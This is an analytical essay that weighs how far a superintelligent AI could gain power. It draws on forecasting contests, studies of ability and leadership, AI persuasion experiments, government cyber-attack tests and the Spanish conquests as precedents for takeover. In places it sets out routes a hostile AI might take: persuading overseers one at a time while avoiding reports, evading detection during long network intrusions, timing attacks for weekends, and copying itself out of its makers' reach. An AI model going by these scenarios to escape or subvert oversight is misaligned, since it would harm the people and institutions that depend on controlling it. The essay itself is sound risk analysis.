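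### What another decimal place is worth

One forum writer has argued that successive gains in predictive accuracy add less and less capability. For example, an insurer sells a policy that pays out $1 million if some event happens, and the customer will pay at most $100,000 for the policy. If the insurer is 90% sure that the event won't happen, it breaks even on average. At 99%, it expects to make $90,000. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds $9,000, and going to 99.99% adds another $900. Each step cuts the chance of a payout tenfold but adds only a tenth as much profit as the step before.

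The sums are right, but they describe customers becoming safer more than an insurer learning about them. An insurer that learns more about a fixed group of customers will find that some are riskier than it thought. It gains the ability to tell riskier customers from safer ones, which can be worth a lot against a rival that can't.

Suppose half of an insurer's 1,000 customers face no risk and the other half each face a 2% risk of a $1 million loss. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone $10,000 and breaks even. A better-informed rival offers the safe customers $9,000 policies, takes all 500 of them and makes $4.5 million. The first insurer keeps the risky customers, collects $5 million from them and expects to pay out $10 million. It can raise its prices afterwards, but by then it has lost the safe half of the market.

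Greater accuracy has a different effect when a plan has many steps. If 1,000 steps must all go right and each goes right 99% of the time, independently, the plan works about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step it works 37% of the time, at 99.99% about 90%, and at 99.999% about 99%. The second tenfold cut in errors adds more to the chance of success than the first, and only the third adds less. A planner who can notice and repair mistakes would need less accuracy to begin with. So the forum argument holds for a single bet of fixed size, but in longer tasks the returns to accuracy can rise for quite a while before they fall.

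### AI forecasters against the best humans

In 2025 the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of AI. A year later it was hard to tell them apart. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the same questions. It hides the professionals' answers from the bots and combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores:

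| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The two scores from 2026 are too close to zero to show that either side was better. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Individually, humans took nine of the top ten places that spring and six in the summer, including the first four. Combining more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

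On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and entrants only had to forecast about four months ahead. But if one person can win on that budget, nobody is likely to keep a large lead in this kind of forecasting for long.

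In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, reports in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that in February the median superforecaster expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028.

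These contests used questions whose outcomes were not yet known. Some earlier claims of parity came from testing models on past events, and *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting those claims because information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

ForecastBench also shows how hard it is to improve on a crowd's forecast. Entrants could see the market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied the market price. After he corrected for the number of tests, no entry did significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 50. With the price, they scored 68.1, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

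So AI has caught up with the best humans at ordinary forecasting but hasn't clearly passed them. Both may be close to the limit of what anyone could know about such questions, or AI may have happened to draw level in 2026 and may keep improving. Such judgements can become outdated quickly. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he thought they were close.

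Nearly all these questions are about what will happen, but a planner mostly wants to know what will happen if it does one thing rather than another. AI systems have not yet been shown to forecast that well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner about the effects of a choice. If one party tends to win elections during recessions, a forecaster will rightly predict a weak economy after its victories, even if its policies do no harm.

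Researchers at the institute are studying the difference with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which nobody can do with a real election. AI forecasts over many years remain largely untested, so the part of Barak and Edelman's argument about long horizons still depends mainly on human evidence.

### Are the people in charge unusually clever?

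If a talent for processing information were the key to leading companies or countries, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in tests of it. They cite scores from Swedish army entrance examinations, collected by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Swedish men working as | Score (standard deviations above average) | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
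| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors scored higher than the chief executives of large companies and earned a third as much. But chief executives' scores rise steadily with the size of their company, as one would expect if ability helps a chief executive.

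The economists Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer studied the same question using results from tests that more than a million Swedish men took at about age 18. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. On a combined measure of cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability, he was in the top 5%. For every chief executive of a large company, Sweden had more than a hundred male managers who had better combinations of these traits but never got such a job.

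Pay follows a similar pattern. Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared test scores and wages for about 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose strongly with pay up to around €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Very high pay therefore seems to depend heavily on luck, family background or personality.

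More intelligence might still help people at the top. As one of the essay's readers pointed out, people selected for several qualities average lower on each one than people selected for that quality alone. If success depends equally on four unrelated traits, people who are three standard deviations above average in the combination will typically be only 1.5 above average in each trait, even though every one of them would do better with more of any trait. The Swedish test also provides little information about extreme ability, because the top score on its nine-point scale covers about one man in 25.

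Since 1971, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who did exceptionally well on college entrance tests at around 13. In one group of 320, each in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44% had doctorates by age 38. Even among children in the top 1%, those with the highest scores later earned more doctorates and patents than those who only just qualified. Greater ability therefore still brought returns at a level far above that of most chief executives.

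Barak and Edelman would expect ability to help people earn doctorates and patents. But the study also followed about 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematics into middle age, and 2.3% of them had become senior executives at Fortune 500 or similarly well-known companies, many times the rate in the general population. Some of the difference must come from their families and schools, since clever children who take such tests often have educated parents.

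All these people have human brains, and comparisons among them may not tell us much about minds far outside the human range. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to pay, but a player three metres tall would transform the game. Barak replied to this kind of objection that computing has only one great threshold, which humans have already crossed. Beyond it, any computer can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. But some computers would take far longer than others. A pocket-sized computer from the 1980s could in principle run a modern weather model, but it would finish too late for the forecast to be useful.

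### Fund managers and the paradox of skill

Investing offers cleaner evidence than business, because results are visible to everyone and fund managers are highly motivated to succeed. If some managers were much better than others, last year's winners would tend to win again. Mark Carhart tested this in 1997 using more than 30 years of data on American mutual funds. He found that nearly all the persistence in fund performance could be explained by costs and by the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising for a while. The main exception was the continued poor performance of the worst funds.

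Jonathan Berk and Richard Green showed in 2004 that the same pattern would appear even if some fund managers were more skilled than others. Investors would give the best manager more money, and the manager would run out of good ideas for investing it. The fund would keep growing until its returns were no better than any other fund's, so the manager's skill would show up in the fund's size.

The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin describes another difficulty, which he calls the paradox of skill. As competitors improve, their abilities usually become more alike, while chance varies as much as before, so luck accounts for more of the difference in their results. Suppose differences in skill give funds' yearly returns a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and luck gives them one of 4. Skill then accounts for 36% of the variance. If the worst managers give up and the standard deviation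 due to skill falls to 1.5 points, its share drops to 12%, even though the average manager is now better. Baseball may be an example. No major-league player has batted .400 over a full season since Ted Williams in 1941, though batters have probably not become worse.

But the paradox applies only to rivals of similar ability. In the same example, a newcomer whose skill added ten points a year to its return would beat an average fund in about 96% of years. A superintelligence's advantage would depend on whether it could get that far ahead when the prices it trades at already reflect what its rivals know.

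### Medallion

At least one fund, Medallion, has beaten the market by too much and for too long for luck to plausibly explain it. Medallion belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, who preferred to hire scientists and code-breakers over people from Wall Street. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after its very high fees.

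Its edge on any one trade was tiny. Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, reportedly said it was right 50.75% of the time. Over enough bets, even a small edge makes an overall gain nearly certain, as it does for a good poker player. With equal stakes and independent bets, someone with Mercer's figure has a 52% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 93% chance after 10,000. After a million, losing overall is practically impossible.

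Size is the fund's main limit. Buying shares pushes up their price, so a large enough order wipes out its own profit. For example, a trade might make 0.1% if it had no effect on the price. If a $1 million order moves the price by 0.02%, and the effect grows with the square root of the order's size, as it roughly does in real markets, that order earns $800. The most profitable order, about $11 million, earns around $3,700, and a $25 million order earns nothing. The fund's owners can make more by finding more trades of this kind, but not by raising each order above its most profitable size.

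Renaissance therefore closed Medallion to outsiders and paid out profits to keep the fund at around $10 billion. The firm's larger funds for other investors have had much weaker results. In 2020 one of them lost about a fifth of its value while Medallion made 76%.

Medallion earned more than $100 billion in trading profits over those 30 years. The American government spends that much in less than a week. In 2021, Simons and other current and former Renaissance executives agreed to pay as much as $7 billion to settle a dispute with the tax authorities. One of the most successful prediction systems yet built made its owners extremely rich, but it did not enable them to refuse the government's tax demands. A hidden AI with a similar edge could pay for a great deal of computing power and hired help, but it would still need to turn its wealth into power over its opponents.

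### Giving AI systems money

Early tests of AI in business went badly. In spring 2025, Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, with help from the company Andon Labs. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and let employees talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money. In autumn 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks. Two made money and four lost money, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which lost more than 60%. Results over two weeks in such a volatile market mostly reflect luck, but losses that heavy suggest that several models took reckless risks.

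Newer models have done better in a simulated vending business that Andon Labs designed. Each model starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, the best result up to then. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. If that is right, these systems could have done much better even at running a simple shop.

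Developers of specialised forecasting systems claim larger gains. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, which Alexander accepts could be luck. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, made 6% between June and September 2026 on $100,000 bet on the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months.

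That is almost 16 doublings. A gambler who stakes everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses has one chance in 65,536 of doing as well, so about 15 in a million such gamblers would succeed. Few people bet like that, and Preseen's tools have done well in other contests, so skill probably played a part. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people hear about returns like this because they are unusually high. The winnings also can't keep growing at that rate, because another seven months would bring them to over $100 billion, far more than the people on the other side of the bets have to lose.

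Fantasy football is a useful test because money can't buy a better start. Managers pick a virtual team and score points according to how the real players perform. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) followed seven teams run on chatbots' instructions for the first eight rounds of the 2026–27 English season. They averaged 499 points, about the same as the average human's 502 but some 75 points behind the top 1,000 humans. The previous season had more than 13 million teams, so a top 1,000 will include many lucky ones, and the gap in skill is probably smaller. The chatbots were as disciplined as the best managers about transfers but worse at choosing a captain, whose points count double. Predicting who will play is particularly difficult because it often depends on injuries and coaches' private decisions.

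AI forecasts are already affecting trading. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest to buy them, and that Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving ordinary investors little chance of a profit. If he is right, the systems will mostly trade against each other, without easy gains from careless human bettors. Luck will then decide more of the results because the competitors will be more evenly skilled, an effect known as the paradox of skill.

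## Persuasion and computer attacks by AI systems

Medallion made its owners rich, but the government could still tax them. An AI with hostile aims might seek control more directly, by persuading people to help it or by breaking into the computers they depend on. Researchers have tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders and on networks built by security experts. The systems improved so quickly during 2026 that the month of each test matters.

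### Chatbots against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. Each listener rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten positions on British policy. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for that position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, to show how much ratings change without persuasion.

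The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 competitive debaters. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours, and the best could win up to £1,000.

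| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted agreement by about 13 points. Of the listeners who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders reliably matched the AI's average.

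The coached debaters had eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But they became only about one point more persuasive, which could easily have been chance.

### How much of the lead was speed

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg's team therefore tested a restricted AI whose replies were about as long and as slow as a debater's. It was almost exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

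So the AI beat the debaters mainly because it could say more in the time, which is an advantage in speed more than in intelligence. The test may understate the AI's skill at equal speed, since the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. The AI was also instructed to persuade by providing information, a strategy that suits long messages better than short ones. Even so, the results show little sign that the AI can find arguments no human could. World-class debaters were only about twice as persuasive as members of the public, so there may be a fairly low limit to what skill at arguing can achieve in a short chat with a stranger.

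The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and listeners were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. These correlations between group averages don't prove that making more claims caused the persuasion, but they suggest that an AI that makes things up would lose little by doing so in a single conversation.

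Earlier measurements had made AI persuasion look less promising. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared single political messages written by 24 language models of very different sizes and shown to about 26,000 readers. Persuasiveness rose with size, but with sharply diminishing returns. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth as large, and most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic. Later that year, a study of conversations with nearly 77,000 people found that training and instructing a model to persuade mattered more than making it bigger. The first result was sound for single messages, but it did not show that AI persuasion had almost reached its limit, because a single message gives a model no chance to use its speed.

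### Raising real money

People can change their opinion without giving anything up, so the team also tested whether AI could persuade them to donate money. The AI competed against 18 canvassers recruited from Appco UK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After each conversation, the listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per listener and the AI about 21 pence more. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but more of its lead came from bigger gifts. This is a striking result against professionals, but the conditions suited the AI. The canvassers usually work face to face, and the listeners were giving away a small sum they had just earned.

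### Do the effects last?

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The listeners who had been asked for donations got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected what they gave.

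A persuader who needs lasting support would therefore have to persuade people repeatedly. Chatbots are well placed to do that because hundreds of millions of people use them every week, but it is unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Some harmful acts require only a brief change of mind. An employee who gives an AI access to a secure system may regret it the next day, too late to prevent the harm.

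The researchers didn't tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Many may have guessed when it was an AI, because a person can't write 300 words in a second. Listeners rated the restricted AI as more human-like than the unrestricted one, but the unrestricted one persuaded them more. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. But a neutral label is very different from a warning that the writer is trying to take over the world, and someone who has had that warning can stop reading.

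### Persuading people against their interests

Listeners had little at stake in the ten policy positions and the £1 bonus. A hostile AI would need people to risk their jobs or their freedom, and the results may not carry over to such requests. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller with listeners who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, and an AI's overseers would presumably know a good deal about AI.

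Proponents might answer that an AI needs to persuade only one overseer, but each attempt also risks exposure. Suppose that an AI asks its overseers for help one at a time, and that each has a 2% chance of agreeing, a 10% chance of reporting the request, and an 88% chance of doing nothing. The AI will get help before anyone reports it at most about one time in six, however many overseers there are. If it became three times as persuasive and the risk of a report stayed the same, that chance would rise to about 38%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an ability that wins elections or raises money could still be inadequate for a conspiracy, which, unlike an election campaign, may not survive being reported to the authorities.

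In an open contest such as an election, both sides can use AI, and if their systems are equally persuasive, neither gains much over the other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that build the systems, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. That power would be considerable, but the companies would hold it openly, and governments could regulate them.

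### A simulated network with no defenders

Breaking into a computer doesn't require anyone's agreement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems' ability to do this on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack on one of AISI's test networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed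 before.

No live defenders were present in these tests. The networks were small and had no defensive software, the models started with access to the networks, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The results therefore show that the models could find their way through a weakly protected network that nobody was watching.

Computer attacks also show how diminishing returns can be misleading. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power a model used during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase produced roughly the same improvement, as extra search did for Leela. But an attacker who needs all 32 steps may gain little from completing 31. When the average rose from 16 steps to 22, finished attacks went from none to three in ten, so a modest improvement in skill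 greatly changed what an attacker could do.

### A stronger network

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. AISI did not plant any route for an attacker to find. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

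In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported tests of three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and used $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

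This time the network ran automatic protection software, but again no person or AI was responding to attacks. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public models. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. The network was small and had no real users.

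In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help.

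A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 85%. On evasion, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. If these scores are a fair guide, the new model was much better at breaking into systems but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

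That matters most in long attacks. Suppose each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a defender, independently of the others. The attacker then has about a 19% chance of finishing without alerting anyone. If the risk per step falls to 1%, that chance rises to about 72%. An alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. A 15-hour attack could start after a security team goes home on Friday and finish before the team returns.

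### Help for the defenders

Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems for weaknesses. AISI describes a case in which a model found a dangerous fault in the settings of a cloud computing system, at a cost of less than £150. The fault would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers could understand the fault once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

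An attacker needs to find only one way in, though, while the defender has to close them all. Suppose a network has ten weaknesses and the defender has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one that remains, it will get in about 61% of the time. Raising the defender's chance to 99% cuts that to about 9%. Both estimates assume that the weaknesses the defender misses are no harder for the attacker to find than the others. If both sides use the same model, the attacker will probably overlook many of the same weaknesses and get in less often.

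The defender can also search for flaws first, if it gets the best models first. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate from July 2026 that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading private ones at computer attacks. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Companies with early access therefore have a few months to repair their systems before criminals can run an equally capable model without restrictions. They would not have that time against a new model that turned on its own developer.

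There is much less evidence about defence than about attack. One cheap discovery shows that the models can help defenders, but it doesn't show how often a defended network would withstand an attack. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations, which should give a better idea of that.

### Keeping what an attack gains

In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack seriously disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that many of the department's online benefit services were still unavailable on the fifth day, and that the government had not yet said who was responsible.

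Shutting down an organisation's website is much easier than running the organisation. An intruder who controls its computers can read its files and give orders in its managers' names, but only until the staff notice and disconnect the machines. The staff can then restore their data from backups and meet in person to decide what to do. The intruder usually can't stop them, because the staff still control the building and the power supply. Influence over people's opinions can also be lost, since they talk to others and may change their minds again.

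Some gains from computer attacks do last. A victim cannot make a stolen weapon design secret again, and an AI that copied itself to a hostile country's data centre might be beyond its makers' reach. Attacks are also cheap to repeat. At $168 each, a thousand attempts like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, and an attacker who succeeded in only 5% of them would have access to 50 networks. If it struck them all at once, there might not be enough specialists to repair them quickly. But governments would learn from an attack on that scale that they had an enemy, and could start shutting down the data centres it might be using.

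## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. The peoples living there did not all unite against him, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital with an army made up almost entirely of local people. Some writers on AI risk treat this and other campaigns of the period as evidence that a small force can take over a much larger society.

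The best-known version of this argument is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020). He argues that an AI starting with few resources could win without almost godlike intelligence or technology. The Spanish and Portuguese conquerors had better technology than their opponents and perhaps more cunning, but in his view not that much more. Kokotajlo isn't a historian, and at first he relied on Wikipedia. He later read three long histories and decided that his original claims were correct.

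### Three campaigns

Cortés did not have permission to conquer Mexico. Hennessy (1993) explains in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors* that the governor of Cuba had backed the expedition for trade. Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat, then marched inland, fighting some peoples and allying with others. In November 1519 he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital. He took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months. Then a second Spanish force, twice the size of his own, landed to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the new force and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rebelled.

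In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out of the Aztec capital with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state and an old enemy of the Aztecs. They returned in May 1521 to besiege the capital, which fell in August. Kokotajlo estimates that about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies fought 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, which means Spaniards made up about 1% of the attacking force.

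Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The empire had more than nine million people, according to a Macmillan history textbook, but it was in the middle of an epidemic and a civil war in which the emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, then ambushed Atahualpa at their meeting and took him hostage. The Incas paid an enormous ransom, but Pizarro killed Atahualpa and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies. In 1536 Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet emperor, rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

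The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted ports more than territory. From 1506 he tried to seize the places that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510 and Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, in 1511. His opponents had more cannons than he did in several of his battles.

### Checking the figures

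The number of Spaniards in Peru is fairly well established. Hennessy takes the same figure of 168 for Cajamarca, where Pizarro captured Atahualpa, from the historian James Lockhart's study of the men who were there. But Lockhart objects to calling them soldiers. Only one, a Greek gunner, had been a professional soldier, and the others came from many different trades.

The number of local warriors is much less certain. Kokotajlo's highest figure for the Aztec side is nearly four times his lowest, and the Spaniards who reported on these battles had reasons to exaggerate their opponents' numbers.

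Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success. He writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but the Portuguese attack on Aden failed that year, leaving the Red Sea open to rival traders. Albuquerque did not gain lasting control of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. He won a strong position in the spice trade but did not take over the societies around the Indian Ocean, and the Portuguese ruled little land beyond their ports. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, notes that Europeans in Africa and Asia gained mostly small coastal footholds while the Ottomans, the Mughals and others were building vast land empires.

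### Weapons and ships

Kokotajlo, his critics and historians have suggested several reasons why such small forces did so well. Most of these reasons fit some of the campaigns better than others:

| Explanation | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and ships | Yes | Yes | Mainly ships |
| Disease | Partly | Yes, before Pizarro arrived | No |
| Civil war and local allies | Yes | Yes | Allies, but no civil war |
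| Experience of earlier conquests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diplomatic skill | Perhaps | Perhaps | Little sign of it |

The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, gunpowder or horses. Horses let the Spaniards move quickly in open country, and a man who brought one received a double share of the spoils. But Hennessy points out that horses were a hindrance in thick woods and narrow passes, and that Spanish weapons lost much of their advantage once people got used to them. Cannons were slow to reload and useless when wet. One horseman suffocated in his armour while fleeing, and some Spaniards switched to the padded cloth that the Aztecs wore.

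In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo adds that the Spaniards' handguns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. He accepts that armour helped them a great deal, but the Aztecs still nearly wiped them out several times.

Ships mattered in two of the campaigns. Cortés put 13 small warships on the lake around Tenochtitlan, which helped him cut off the city's food. Kokotajlo thinks the Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and cannons than their enemies in the Indian Ocean. They also had little competition at sea. According to the London Review Bookshop's page on *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman argues that this was because local rulers cared mainly about land and were largely indifferent to war and trade at sea.

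Kokotajlo tests whether equipment was enough by imagining that Cortés finds 500 local warriors, gives them all his equipment, trains them to use it expertly and leaves. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés. He thinks they might have succeeded under an exceptional commander, but that it would be a strange coincidence if one small part of Europe had produced so many exceptional commanders at once.

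He is probably right that equipment was not enough, but the Spaniards in this comparison had advantages besides skill. The 500 warriors could not have replaced lost horses or gunpowder, while Cortés got fresh supplies and men from Spanish ships reaching the coast. The force that came to arrest him was larger than the one he had landed with, and most of its survivors joined him. The warriors might also have done rather well if they had been Tlaxcalans, with the whole Tlaxcalan army behind them.

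### The dispute about disease

Hennessy calls disease the key factor in the Spanish conquests. He cites estimates that Mexico's population fell 92%, from 25 million in 1512 to 1.9 million by 1580, and Peru's fell 85%, from 10 million in 1530 to 1.5 million by 1590. Historians disagree widely about the starting populations. The historian Matthew Restall also puts epidemics first among five factors he thinks explain the outcome, according to SuperSummary's guide to his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

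Kokotajlo originally attributed the conquests to technology and cunning and gave disease little weight. When readers objected, he added a caveat that small forces can conquer large regions "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading the histories, he withdrew the caveat.

The timing partly supports him. The population fell over 60 or 70 years, but Cortés took Tenochtitlan in two. He was ruling through Moctezuma before smallpox reached Mexico, and the Aztecs had driven him out before it reached their capital. Smallpox then killed many of the city's defenders, including the new emperor, but also many of Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies.

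The number of Aztec warriors killed by disease can't alone explain the Spanish victory either. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. If disease had killed nine tenths of the Aztec warriors and no Spaniards, Cortés's original force would still have been outnumbered about 100 to 1. But an epidemic on that scale also kills commanders and the people who grow food, which does harm beyond the loss of warriors.

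An epidemic struck Peru before the Spanish conquest. It probably killed the previous emperor and his chosen heir, and their deaths led to the war between Atahualpa and his brother. In Africa and Asia, disease mostly worked against the Europeans.

Albuquerque's campaign shows that a small force can succeed without an epidemic, but he conquered much less than Cortés or Pizarro. Both of Kokotajlo's examples of a whole empire falling involve an epidemic, and one also involves a civil war, so he seems to have dropped the caveat too quickly. Disease also helps explain why the Spaniards stayed in power, because the populations that might have overthrown them kept shrinking.

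### Allies with aims of their own

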